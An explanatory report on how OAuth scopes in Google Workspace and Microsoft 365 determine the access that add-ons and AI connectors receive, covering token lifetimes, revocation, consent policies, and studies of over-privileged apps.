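# OAuth Scopes and the Access Granted to AI Add-ons

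## How an app gets access to a workspace account

Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 are online office suites that hold an organisation's mail, files, calendars and contacts. Other companies write software that works with this data, including add-ons, which are extensions that run inside products such as Gmail, Docs, Outlook or Teams. AI assistants reach the same accounts through connectors, which give an assistant tools it can call in another service. Add-ons and connectors usually get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow an app to act on an account without giving it the password.

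The current version, OAuth 2.0, dates from October 2012. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) opens with the problems of the older practice, in which the owner of an account gave an app the password. The app had to store the password, typically in readable form. It could then reach far more than it needed, and the owner could not limit it to part of the data or to a period of time. Shutting out one app meant changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any one of those apps exposed the password and all the data it protected.

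OAuth instead gives each app its own credential. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a credential that works only for what she approved. She approves scopes, which are named permissions such as "read all mail" that an app requests and a service enforces. An app's grant is the set of scopes that someone has approved for it on an account or in an organisation.

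### One grant, step by step

Hardt distinguishes four roles. The resource owner is whoever can give access to the data, usually the user. The client is the app. The authorization server signs users in, gets their approval and issues credentials. The resource server holds the data and answers requests for it through an API, the interface that programs use. In a workspace suite, the same provider, Google or Microsoft, runs both servers.

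**Registration.** Before any user is involved, the developer registers the app with the provider, giving details such as its name, its website and the web address to which users should return after approving it. The provider issues a public client identifier, and usually a secret as well if the app runs on a server that can keep one. Hardt leaves the procedure to the provider, so the provider decides how closely to vet an app at this point. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains that registration in Microsoft 365 creates one global record of the app. Installing the app in a tenant, which is one organisation's separate instance of the suite, creates a local counterpart that holds the permissions.

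When the user clicks something like "connect my mailbox", the app redirects the browser to the authorization server with the app's identifier, the return address and a list of scopes chosen by the developer. A sample request in Microsoft's developer documentation includes scopes for both reading the user's calendar and sending mail as the user. Google recommends requesting each scope only when the app needs it. For example, an app that can save events should not request calendar access until the user presses the button to add one. Developers can ignore this recommendation.

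The provider signs the user in on its own page, so the app never sees the password. It then shows a consent screen that lists the permissions the app wants and names the app's publisher. Microsoft skips this screen if it finds an earlier approval that covers the same permissions. Google lets the user approve only some of the permissions, and if the user approves at least one, it issues credentials along with a list of what the user allowed. "The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" (Hardt) also lets the provider's authorization server ignore some or all of the requested scopes as a matter of policy, provided it tells the app which scopes it issued.

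The provider sends the browser back to the app's return address with a short authorization code attached. The code does not give access by itself. The app sends it directly to the authorization server, together with the app's secret, and receives the access credentials in exchange. This keeps the credentials out of the browser, where other software might read them. Hardt recommends that a code expire within ten minutes and forbids using it twice. A server that receives the same code again must refuse it and should cancel any credentials it issued the first time. Apps that run on a phone or inside a browser page cannot store a secret safely, so *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, requires a one-off proof that the app redeeming the code is the one that started the exchange.

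The app receives an access token, a string that represents particular scopes and a particular lifetime, which is one hour in Hardt's examples. It is typically a bearer token, which means that anyone who has it can use it without further proof of identity or intent (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond OAuth*).

**The API call.** The app attaches the token to each request for data. The resource server must check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. The user need not be present. The server has no record of what the user wanted done, so, as Sharma and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish one permitted action from another.

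All of this enforcement depends on what the scope means, which OAuth leaves largely to the provider. Hardt defines a scope as a list of case-sensitive strings, separated by spaces and in any order, each of which adds to the access requested. The authorization server defines the strings. The standard sets no common vocabulary or level of detail, and only recommends that providers document their scope requirements. A mail service could comply by offering a single scope that covers everything or a separate one for every folder. According to Longo and colleagues, Microsoft has more than 300 permissions, which by convention combine a resource, an operation and an optional constraint on reach. This convention is specific to Microsoft, so a developer who knows it still has to learn Google's scopes separately.

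### How long a grant lasts

An access token may expire after an hour. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the app exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to approve the app again each time. The app sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the server that holds the data. The new access tokens can carry the same scopes as the original grant or fewer, but no additional ones. The exchange happens without a consent screen or any action by the user.

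The provider decides how long an app can keep renewing its access. OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire, according to *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Watson adds that many providers have begun to issue shorter-lived tokens, partly because mail and health data seem too sensitive for indefinite access. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 24 hours by default for apps that run entirely in a browser page and 90 days for most others. Microsoft issues a new refresh token each time an app uses one, so an app that does this regularly can go a long time without involving the user. Google limits refresh tokens to seven days for most apps that their developers still have marked as in testing.

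Microsoft's consent screen includes the line "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", but gives no end date for that access. The permission behind this line comes automatically with any delegated permission, the kind an app uses on behalf of a signed-in user.

Revocation can end access sooner. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a way for an app to cancel its own tokens, for instance when the user uninstalls it. The user can also withdraw the grant, and the provider can cancel tokens if it suspects an attack. Some access tokens contain all the information a resource server needs, so the server doesn't check with the authorization server that they are still valid. Such a token may keep working after it is revoked, until it expires. Short token lifetimes are one way to limit the damage.

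Changing the password, which most people would try first, does not reliably end an app's access. The app never had the password. It uses a refresh token, a separate credential that a password change invalidates only if the provider has chosen to link the two. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues permit providers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change but do not require it.

Whether an app keeps its access after a password change depends on the provider. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password revokes the access and refresh tokens of apps that use mail scopes. Apps built on Apps Script, Google's own scripting platform, are exempt even if they read mail. Grants without mail access can also remain valid. Nylas' support note *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid* describes calendar-only grants that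 still work after the change. At Microsoft, the outcome depends on the type of app and on who changes the password. When users change their own passwords, refresh tokens held by server-based apps remain valid. When an administrator resets the password, Microsoft revokes those tokens if the reset is made in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre, but not if it is made in the Azure portal.

Changing the account's password cuts off many Google apps that read mail, and Microsoft lets an administrator revoke all of a user's refresh tokens. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a notice about attackers who trick people into approving a malicious app, is therefore slightly too absolute. It warns that only the victim can end the access, by removing the app in the account's security settings, and that a new password will not end it. The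 advice is still right as a rule of thumb, because few users could know which case they are in.

Cancelling an app's tokens does not necessarily withdraw the user's approval. When a user signs in to an app, Microsoft checks for an existing record of consent and shows the consent screen only if it finds none. If the tokens are gone but the record remains, the app can get new tokens at the next sign-in without asking for consent again. Removing the app itself prevents this. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a standard command that an organisation's security tool could use to revoke all of a user's tokens at once.

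### On whose behalf, and with whose approval

When an app acts for a signed-in user, it has what Microsoft calls delegated access. The app and the user each need authorization, so the app can reach only what both its permission and the user's own access cover. For example, a delegated permission to read all files lets the app read only the files that the user can already open. The same permission may therefore expose more files when a chief executive signs in than when a junior employee does.

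Application permissions are not limited to what a particular user can access. The app holds them and uses them with no user signed in, and Microsoft intends them for background jobs such as backup. Microsoft gives the example of a file-reading permission that has the same name in both forms. The delegated form lets an app read only the files the user can access, while the application form covers every file in the tenant. Anyone reading a list of an app's permissions therefore needs to know each permission's type as well as its name.

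The OAuth flow is shorter in this case. The app presents its own credentials to the authorization server and gets an access token, with no redirect, consent screen or code. Someone must have arranged the access beforehand. Hardt advises against issuing a refresh token here, and the app has little use for one because it can request a new access token with its own credentials at any time. The flow doesn't depend on any user's password. Google's counterpart is the service account, which belongs to the app and needs no user's consent.

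Who may approve an app is separate from whom it acts for. User consent lets a person approve access to their own data, while administrator consent lets an administrator approve access for themselves or for the whole organisation. In Microsoft's system, only an administrator can approve application permissions and many of the more powerful delegated permissions. An administrator can also approve an ordinary delegated permission on everyone's behalf. The app then still acts within each user's own access, but users never see a consent screen and may not know that the app has permission.

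Microsoft does not count permissions that other developers define for their own services as high-privilege, so these permissions do not require an administrator's approval, whatever they expose. Longo and colleagues also describe a narrower form of approval in Teams, which lets a person who owns two teams admit an app to one but not the other.

### Least privilege and its dimensions

All these limits follow the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its work requires. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues apply it to OAuth by recommending that an access token carry the minimum needed "for the particular application or use case". They also recommend limiting each token to one or a few resource servers, and to certain resources and actions, and checking those limits on every request. In the IETF's terms, these are strong recommendations rather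 than requirements.

The words "application or use case" cover two different standards, the minimum access an app needs for everything it does and the minimum it needs for a single job. The two are nearly the same for an app that prints address labels. But a general assistant may need to do almost anything with a mailbox at some point, so its minimum as an application is close to full access, while any one job could need very little. An app is usually considered over-scoped if it holds more permission than its stated function needs. This test follows the first standard, so it is lenient for any app whose stated function is broad.

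A permission can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. It limits which actions an app may take, such as reading, drafting, sending or deleting, and which objects those actions may touch, from a single message to every mailbox in the tenant. A permission to read all of an organisation's mail is narrow in the actions it allows but about as broad as possible in the objects it covers. Permissions also differ in how long they last, and as the refresh token shows, the provider often decides this without the user choosing anything.

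The last dimension is conditions, which must hold before an otherwise permitted action can go ahead. Sharma and colleagues give the examples of a $500 cap on each payment and a ban on mail to outside domains without a manager's approval. They place such rules in a separate layer, access-control policy, which administrators typically write in advance for all tasks. They consider the separation important because a $500 cap does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

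These distinctions apply even to a simple office task, such as asking an AI assistant to summarise this week's mail from one client and save draft replies, but never to send them.

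## What platforms let add-ons and AI connectors ask for

An AI assistant can request only the scopes that a provider has defined. The mail task therefore depends on whether Google or Microsoft offers a scope limited to one client's messages, and whether either lets an app save a draft without also letting it send one. Both companies publish lists of their scopes and the review or approval each scope requires.

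### Google's scopes and review tiers

Google sorts Gmail scopes into three tiers. Non-sensitive scopes need only a basic check of the app. Sensitive scopes cover specific user data and need additional verification. Restricted scopes give wide access to user data and have their own verification process. A developer who stores restricted data on servers or transmits it must also go through a security assessment. Most AI assistants run their models on remote servers, so a developer whose assistant reads mail through a restricted scope will usually need this assessment.

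| Gmail scope | What it allows | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | See and edit labels | Non-sensitive |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail as the user | Sensitive |
| `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, but not the text of messages | Restricted |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages and settings | Restricted |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail | Restricted |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, compose and send mail, but not delete it permanently at once | Restricted |
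| Full mail access | All of the above, plus immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |

The tiers depend more on what an app can see than on what it can do. An app needs only a sensitive scope to send mail in the user's name, but it needs a restricted scope to see who wrote to whom, even if it cannot read the messages or send anything. This makes sense as privacy protection, because sending a message does not by itself let the app see the mailbox. It helps less if the user's main worry is a message going out under their name.

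Google's *Restricted Scopes* includes the Google Drive scopes for full access, for reading every file (`drive.readonly`) and even for viewing file metadata. The main alternative is `drive.file`, which Google classes as non-sensitive and recommends. It covers only the files that the user opens or creates with the app, but the app can edit and delete those files as well as read them, which `drive.readonly` does not allow.

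Google's reviewers push developers towards the per-file scope. Under Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, an app whose features involve only uploading, downloading or deleting specific files should not request a broad Drive scope, and a developer who wants an exception must show what functionality the app would lose without it. The developer of an assistant that searches all of a user's files can justify an exception fairly easily, because the per-file scope would not let the assistant search files the user has never opened with it.

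Google's tiers aren't fully consistent across products. Google classifies the scope for reading every Google Docs document as sensitive, but the scope for reading every Drive file, including Docs, as restricted. Calendar has no restricted scopes, so an app that can see and change every event in someone's calendar faces a lighter review than one that can see only the headers of their email.

Google Calendar has some narrow scopes. Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference page for programmers, lists one for viewing only the user's availability, another for viewing events on all calendars and another for changing events on calendars the user owns. An assistant that only needs to find a free hour can request the availability scope, which doesn't reveal what the meetings are about.

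Other operations are available only through a broader scope, according to Cronofy, a company that connects apps to calendars. Cronofy says it needs full calendar access to create a calendar or set the web link on an event, and that the same scope covers deleting calendars. Google's consent screen therefore warns users about permanent deletion. Cronofy says it has no code that can delete a calendar, which may well be true, but the scope would permit deletion if Cronofy added that code.

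### Access limited to what the user has open

An add-on runs inside Gmail or Docs, so Google can tie its access to the item the user has open. Google's *Scopes*, a guide for add-on developers, lists scopes that cover only the open document, spreadsheet or presentation. Gmail has one for the open message's metadata, such as its subject and recipients. Another gives access to the open message's content when the user clicks something in the add-on, and a broader one adds the other messages in the same thread. Calendar has similar scopes for reading or changing the open event.

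Gmail enforces this limit with a short-lived token. When the user acts in the add-on, Gmail passes the add-on's code the open message's identifier and a token for that message. The code needs this token to fetch the message and cannot use it to fetch any other.

This would suit an assistant that drafts a reply to the message on the screen, but not one that writes the weekly summary. That assistant would have to search the mailbox for the client's messages, and Google requires `gmail.readonly` for that, which covers every message in the account. An assistant is more useful when it can work across a mailbox without the user opening each item, but Google's narrowest scopes aren't enough for that.

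Developers can also end up with too much access if they don't set the scopes themselves. Apps Script scans an add-on's code and works out which scopes it needs. For code that uses Gmail, it may choose full access to the mailbox, including permanent deletion. Google requires developers of published add-ons to replace that scope with narrower ones, but a script that someone writes for their own office can keep it.

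According to Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons*, developers of add-ons for Docs, Sheets and Slides can easily have Apps Script limit an add-on to the open file by adding the comment `@OnlyCurrentDoc` to the code. But they have to know about the comment and remember to include it.

### Consent by individual scope

Until 2025, people installing an add-on had to approve all of its scopes together. Google (2025) announced in May that users would be able to approve them one by one, starting with add-ons that run on a developer's own web server. Add-ons of this kind built after 27 May had to support the change, and existing ones had until 1 December. Someone who uses an add-on only in Gmail could then refuse the scopes it requests for Calendar. If they later open a part of the add-on that needs a missing scope, the add-on can request it again.

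The May announcement left out add-ons built in Apps Script. Google (2025) planned to start including them in August, beginning with published add-ons for Docs, Sheets and Slides, but later moved the start to the second week of December. In late November, Google (2025) said published web apps and the remaining Workspace add-ons built in Apps Script would follow soon.

The May announcement also said that the choice of individual scopes does not apply when an administrator installs an add-on or updates its permissions from the admin console. Google said only that this might change in future, and neither later announcement mentions it. Employees of an organisation that installs its add-ons centrally may therefore never get to choose which scopes to grant.

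The new screen also applies only to new grants. An add-on that someone approved in 2024 keeps all the access they approved until the grant expires or they revoke it.

Even where users can choose which scopes to grant, they can't grant only part of one. For the mail task, refusing `gmail.compose` would stop the assistant from saving drafts as well as from sending mail through that scope.

### Microsoft's permissions

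Apps reach most Microsoft 365 data through Microsoft Graph, an API that covers mail, files, calendars, chats and the user directory. In the permission name `Files.Read.All`, `Files` is the resource, `Read` is the operation, and `All` is a constraint that extends the permission to every file the user can open. A delegated permission with no constraint normally covers only data that the signed-in user owns. Other constraints include `Shared`, for items that other people have shared with the user, and `Selected`, for items that someone has picked individually.

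Microsoft has several levels of mail permission. `Mail.ReadBasic` lets an app see messages without their text, previews or attachments, and `Mail.Read` adds those. `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an app create, read, update and delete messages. Microsoft states in its permissions reference that this does not include sending, which requires `Mail.Send`. An app with only `Mail.Send` can send mail and save a copy in the user's sent items, but it can't read the mailbox.

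Microsoft does not separate writing from reading in the same way. On Microsoft's community forum, poiuytrez (2021) objected in the request *Mail.Write permission granularity* that an app that only creates messages must ask for `Mail.ReadWrite`. The developer wanted a separate `Mail.Write` permission and pointed out that Gmail has a scope just for inserting messages. Nobody commented on the request, and Microsoft's reference still lists no such permission.

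An app with the `Mail.ReadWrite` permission can currently rewrite the subject, text or recipients of a message the user has already received. According to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), the company will start blocking such changes on 31 December 2026 unless the app holds a new permission, `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, which needs an administrator's approval. `Mail.ReadWrite` will still be enough for editing drafts. The restriction applies to updating messages, so it does not stop an app from deleting them.

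These descriptions apply to delegated permissions. As application permissions, `Mail.Read`, `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` cover every mailbox in the tenant. An administrator can limit them to particular mailboxes with a separate policy, but the permission names stay the same, so the app's list of permissions doesn't show whether such a policy exists.

**Selecting individual resources.** Microsoft comes closest to per-object permissions in Teams and SharePoint. Resource-specific consent lets a team's owner give an app access to that team alone, but it works for only some Graph features, such as teams, chats and messages in Teams. Microsoft records each permission under the chat or group it belongs to, so the people in charge can check which apps have access there.

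SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and document libraries, uses the `Selected` constraint instead. An administrator first approves a permission such as `Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected`. Someone then specifies in SharePoint which lists the app may use and what it may do with them. A similar permission covers individual list items, and `Sites.Selected` covers whole sites. This takes more work than approving access to everything, because somebody has to choose what the app can reach and keep that choice up to date.

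Microsoft's mail permissions have no `Selected` form. An app cannot ask for one folder or for the messages from one correspondent.

Outlook add-ins have a separate and much shorter set of permission levels. Microsoft's *Understanding Outlook add-in permissions* describes four: restricted, read item, read/write item and read/write mailbox. Each includes everything in the level below. The middle two resemble Google's scopes for the open message. An add-in can also request Graph permissions, as Longo and colleagues point out, so its level may not describe all the access it has.

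### Who may approve an app at Microsoft

Until mid-2025, employees in many organisations could approve a third-party app's access to their files themselves. That July, Microsoft (2025) began changing the default to require them to ask an administrator. The change did not affect organisations that had already blocked user consent, adopted Microsoft's earlier recommended settings or written their own policy.

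The company extended this to mail, calendars, Teams chats and meetings that autumn. According to Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025), users who had already approved an app could keep using it. New users needed an administrator's approval, as did any app that requested additional permissions. Microsoft (2026) announced eight more permissions, for contacts, tasks and lists of relevant people, to take effect in June and July.

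Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* lists 24 permissions that, since the 2025 changes, users can no longer grant on their own. They include `Mail.Read`, `Mail.ReadWrite` and even `Mail.ReadBasic`, which does not show the text of messages. Neither this list nor the eight permissions added in 2026 include `Mail.Send`. Under the default policy, an employee therefore needs an administrator to approve an app that reads the headers of their mail, but can approve an app that sends mail in their name without one. Google's review tiers are also stricter for reading mail than for sending it.

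A second policy, also on by default, makes an exception for popular mail programs by letting users approve Apple Mail, Thunderbird and four others for access through older mail protocols. Microsoft evaluates each policy separately, and users can approve an app if any one policy allows it. Users may therefore still be able to approve an app after an administrator tightens one policy.

Requiring an administrator's approval can still lead to a wider grant, because an administrator who gets one employee's request may approve the app for the whole organisation. The request may also be long, since Microsoft lets an app for organisations request up to 400 permissions in total, and about 155 delegated permissions in a single consent request.

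Administrators can't always see in advance which permissions an app will request. Longo and colleagues compared installing the same Wikipedia app from Word, from Teams and from Microsoft's general marketplace. Only Teams gave any information about the permissions the app would request.

Microsoft has begun to block AI agents from receiving certain high-risk Graph permissions, no matter who approves them. The block applies to agents registered in Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities. If a developer includes a blocked permission in an agent's list of required permissions, Microsoft rejects the request with an error. An assistant registered as an ordinary app is still subject to the usual app rules.

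### The mail task in scopes

On Gmail, the mail task fails its last condition, that the assistant must never send the replies. Google's *Method* page for creating a draft lists `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` and full mail access as the accepted scopes. Its *Method* page for sending a draft, last updated in April 2026, lists the same three, so any app that can create drafts can also send them.

Google's own automation product, Workspace Studio, has the same limitation. It lets users automate sequences of steps, such as labelling or replying to each new message, and Google publishes the scopes that each step uses. "Draft a reply" and "Reply to an email" both use `gmail.compose` and `gmail.readonly`. Google says the product gives each action the minimum permissions it needs, and given the available scopes, this may well be the minimum. A user who picks the drafting step is relying on Workspace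 Studio to stop at the draft, because the scopes would also let it send the reply.

Microsoft separates permission to draft mail from permission to send it. With `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, an assistant can read the client's messages and save replies as drafts, but Graph will block it from sending them. `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets the assistant delete mail, whereas the equivalent pair of Gmail scopes lets it delete only drafts.

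| | Gmail | Microsoft Graph, delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Find and read the client's mail | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read`, or `Mail.ReadWrite`, which includes it |
| Save draft replies | `gmail.compose` | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Prevent sending | Not possible with these scopes | Leave out `Mail.Send` |
| Smallest grant for the whole task | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Reading allowed beyond the task | All other mail, of any date and from anyone, and mail settings | All other mail in the user's mailbox, of any date and from anyone |
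| Actions allowed beyond the task | Send mail to anyone; change or delete the user's other drafts | Delete any message; change the user's other drafts; until the end of 2026, alter received mail |
| Approval | The user can approve, unless the organisation blocks the app; restricted-tier review | An administrator, under the default policy |

A developer could cover the whole task with `gmail.modify` alone, which would shorten the consent screen but also let the assistant relabel, archive and bin any message. The number of scopes on a consent screen is therefore a poor guide to how much access an app gets.

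Nylas, whose software connects apps to many mail providers, gives developers a table of the narrowest scope for each operation. The table matches this translation where the two overlap. Reading messages requires `gmail.readonly` at Google and `Mail.Read` at Microsoft. With `gmail.compose`, an app can read drafts but not other mail.

Neither catalogue has a scope that limits access to messages from this week or from one client. The assistant can limit its search to those messages, but the grant still gives it access to the rest of the mailbox.

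Changing the task can reduce the access an assistant needs. With only `gmail.readonly`, it can write suggested replies in its own window for the user to copy into Gmail. The copying is somewhat tedious, but the assistant can't use the grant to send mail.

Alternatively, the user could open each of the client's messages and ask a Gmail add-on for a reply. The add-on would need access only to the open thread and a scope for composing drafts while in use, so the user would lose the weekly summary. According to Google's guide for add-on developers, the compose scope lets an add-on create new drafts and replies. According to the Gmail catalogue, which classes the scope as non-sensitive, it also allows sending, although the method for sending a stored draft does not accept it. A cautious user should probably assume that the add-on can send messages.

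### What a connector adds

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually accesses Gmail through a connector, which provides tools such as "search messages", "create draft" and "send message". Once the user has approved the scopes, the connector holds the token. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the details, the connector turns this into an API call.

A connector's tools may do less than its OAuth grant allows. For example, a connector with `gmail.compose` could offer a tool for saving drafts but none for sending them. The model would then have no ordinary way to send mail, although Gmail would accept a send request from the connector. Such a connector is a reasonable choice for the mail task on Gmail if the user trusts its operator, who can add a sending tool later without requesting a new scope.

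Published mail connectors tend to offer much more than drafting. *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a blog post by PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI vendors, lists sending, scheduling, forwarding, archiving and deleting mail, as well as drafting it, among the things common connectors can do.

Some assistants let people restrict individual tools. According to PromptArmor, Claude lets people set each tool in a connector to always run, need approval or stay blocked. ChatGPT administrators can allow all of an app's actions, only read actions, or a custom selection. With a custom selection, they also decide whether actions the app gains later are all switched on, switched on only if they are read actions, or left off. That setting matters because a connector's tools can change after someone has approved it.

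Administrators can also turn whole connectors on or off. In ChatGPT, apps start enabled on the Business plan and disabled on the Enterprise and Edu plans. A small company may therefore have connectors available that nobody there decided to allow, while a large one has to enable each one. Microsoft's admin centre lets administrators enable a source for Copilot, the company's AI assistant, or show the source to selected users first.

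A setting called "read only" still carries some risk. PromptArmor points out that a search tool sends the query to an outside service, so a query that contains private information discloses it even if the tool changes nothing. A tool that reads mail may also download attachments, some of which could be malicious.

Gmail or Microsoft Graph enforces the token's scopes but does not receive the assistant's approval settings. If a user has set Claude to ask before sending mail, Claude's own software pauses and asks. If an administrator has set ChatGPT to read only, ChatGPT's software withholds the other actions. The token still permits everything the user approved unless the assistant's maker also obtains a narrower one.

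These settings help protect against a model's poor choices because the model has to go through the software that enforces them. They don't protect against someone who steals the token and calls the API directly, but withholding a scope protects against both.

Administrators also have some controls on the provider's side, which hold even if the assistant's own software fails. In Workspace Studio, they can see all the active automated sequences in their organisation, pause particular ones, or withdraw a single scope, for example removing Drive access while leaving Gmail working. They can also use a Microsoft policy to limit an app to certain mailboxes.

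### Asking for more scopes as needed

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which assistants discover and call a connector's tools. The rules in the November 2025 revision of its specification are meant to keep the first request for access small. When an assistant contacts a connector's server without a suitable token, the server refuses and should name the scopes the request needs, which the assistant should then ask the user to grant. If the server names none, the assistant falls back on the server's published list of scopes, which is supposed to be the minimum for basic use.

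If a later tool call needs more access, the server returns an "insufficient scope" error that lists the missing scopes, and the assistant can ask the user to grant them. For the mail task, an assistant could start with permission to read and ask for permission to draft only when it has a reply to save. The guidance published with the specification recommends starting with low-risk reading and discovery, and advises against catch-all scopes.

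Most of this is recommended rather than required, so a server that publishes one broad scope and requires it for every tool still complies with the protocol. The user then sees only one request, at the start.

A connector to someone else's service often involves two grants. The first lets the assistant use the connector, and the scopes in MCP's rules belong to this grant. The second lets the connector use the outside service, such as Gmail or Microsoft 365. MCP forbids the connector from passing the assistant's token to that service, so the connector must hold a separate token with scopes from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue. An assistant might have permission only to call a connector's reading tools while the connector holds `gmail.modify`. The first grant limits what the assistant can request, but anyone who breaks into the connector gets the broader access of the second.

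Slack, the workplace chat service, defines its own scopes, whose names combine an object and an action, such as `chat:write` for posting messages. An app can hold these scopes as a bot with its own presence in the workspace or on behalf of the person who installed it. A bot can generally read private channels only after someone adds it, while an app acting for a person can access that person's private conversations if its scopes allow. PromptArmor lists sending, scheduling, drafting, editing and deleting messages among the actions of Slack connectors.

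### Assistants built into the suite

A built-in assistant comes from the same company as the mailbox, so the user may have no third-party app to approve. Microsoft 365 Copilot works with the data the signed-in user already has permission to see. A connector that uses delegated permissions is also limited to that data, but its scopes narrow the access further. Employees see no such list of scopes to read or refuse when they first use Copilot. If a colleague has accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, Copilot can draw on it when any employee asks a relevant question.

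Google's Workspace Studio shows users its scopes, even though Google also makes the mailbox. The first time a user adds a step that needs Gmail or Drive, Studio requests that access. The sequence of steps then runs in the background with the approved scopes, whether or not the user is signed in.

Google lists one set of scopes for all the steps that use its Gemini models, including "Ask Gemini", "Summarize" and "Recap unread emails". The set covers full access to Drive, Docs and Sheets, plus search across the user's Workspace data. A person who adds a step to summarise some text therefore grants permission to edit and delete every file in their Drive. The set includes no Gmail scope, even though "Recap unread emails" uses email, so the published table may not list all the access these steps use.

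## How much access published apps and connectors request

Developers choose which of Google's and Microsoft's scopes to request. Some researchers have counted the access that apps request, while others have counted the access that organisations have granted or checked how apps use it. To judge whether access was excessive, researchers also had to decide what an app needs, and their results depend a good deal on how they decided.

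### Google apps and what they need

In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts. They installed each app by hand and compared the access it requested with what its description implied it needed. Fifty of the 62 (81%) requested more access than that. Two authors labelled the apps separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

When apps requested more access than they needed, the excess was often large. Uber's travel feature looks for flight confirmations to offer a ride on arrival, but it requests access to every message in the mailbox and to the mail settings. The note-taking app Notability keeps backups in Google Drive, but it requests permission to see, edit, create and delete every file there.

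Only Notability's developer had an obvious alternative, because the app needs only its own files, which `drive.file` would probably cover. Google has no scope for flight confirmations, so an app that searches a mailbox for them has to request far more access than it needs. The figure of 50 includes both kinds of case, so it doesn't show how often the excess access was the developer's fault and how often it was due to gaps in the scope catalogue.

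In an older study, *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart*, Harkous, Rahman and colleagues (2016) isolated the developers' part in excess access by counting an app as over-privileged only if Google already offered a narrower scope that would have been enough. In May 2015 they picked 100 apps at random from the Google Drive apps featured in the Chrome Web Store. For example, they judged that an app needed only per-file access if it let users choose files only through Google's own file picker.

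Sixty-four of the 100 apps failed this test. All 64 were among the 76 apps that had requested access to the whole Drive, so by this test most of those 76 did not need it. Forty-eight of the 64 could have replaced the excess with per-file access. The sample is more than eleven years old, but several of the apps that Li and colleagues examined still had a broad Drive scope.

An app's description may leave out a feature that explains a scope, which would make the app's request look more excessive than it is. Li and colleagues therefore examined 11 of the 62 apps, chosen at random, more closely. Three had public source code, which showed what they did with their access. Canvas, a learning platform, requests full access to Drive but only reads files, so that students can attach them to assignments. Zotero, a citation manager, requests the same access but only reads and edits citations in particular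 documents.

For the other eight apps, the researchers could see only the data that reached the user's browser or phone, because the apps' servers connect to Google directly. Doodle, a scheduling service, sends the browser full calendar events, including titles and descriptions, but displays only when the person is free or busy. Li and colleagues cite this as evidence that Google's scopes are too coarse, although Doodle could apparently have used Google Calendar's availability scope for this part of its work.

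The 81% is a poor estimate for the whole Marketplace because the researchers chose apps in a way better suited to finding variety. They drew the apps from their own Google account pages and the Marketplace's recommendations, and stopped once ten more apps had revealed no new type of data. The list includes WhatsApp, Pokémon Go and many classroom tools, but no general-purpose AI assistant.

Li and colleagues later extended the collection to 218 apps by adding some from Trello, Slack and GitHub, and worked out how each app's access could be reduced. They judged that 176 could work with fewer types of action, such as updating documents but not deleting them, and that 161 needed only the relevant items, such as mail containing receipts. Many apps fell into both groups, so a scope that narrowed only the actions or only the data would still give them more access than they need.

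### When apps need the data

Li and colleagues found that few apps need the ability to fetch data at any hour, which a refresh token gives them. Seven of the 62 Google apps needed data only once, at installation, for instance to set up an account. Another 36 needed it when the user did something, such as saving a diagram from Draw.io to Drive. The remaining 19 needed it on a schedule, like a digital picture frame that collects new photos every day.

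Of the 62 apps, 43 could work with access only while the user was present. In the larger collection, just 6 of 218 needed access at unpredictable times, because they respond to what other people do. One of them builds a piece of software whenever a colleague submits new code, and it would be of little use if it waited for the account's owner to come back online.

AI assistants may fit this pattern less well. The weekly summary of a client's mail could run on a schedule, but an assistant that drafts a reply to each message as it arrives is also responding to other people. If such assistants become common, a larger share of apps will have a good reason for standing access, though not for access to the whole mailbox.

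### Microsoft 365 apps compared with their peers

Longo and colleagues tried to measure the whole Microsoft 365 marketplace but could not access most of it. They found 8,232 listed add-ins in September 2025 but obtained both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 apps, some of which came from outside the marketplace.

Because the marketplace doesn't list permissions, the researchers wrote a program that installed apps in a test tenant, accepted the consent requests as an administrator and recorded the permissions. It succeeded with 432 apps. With others, the consent step failed, the app required registration with its maker, or it requested no permissions to record. The researchers added apps from the Teams and SharePoint catalogues and from a university tenant with more than 35,000 users. The thousands of apps missing from the sample may request more or less access than those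 in it.

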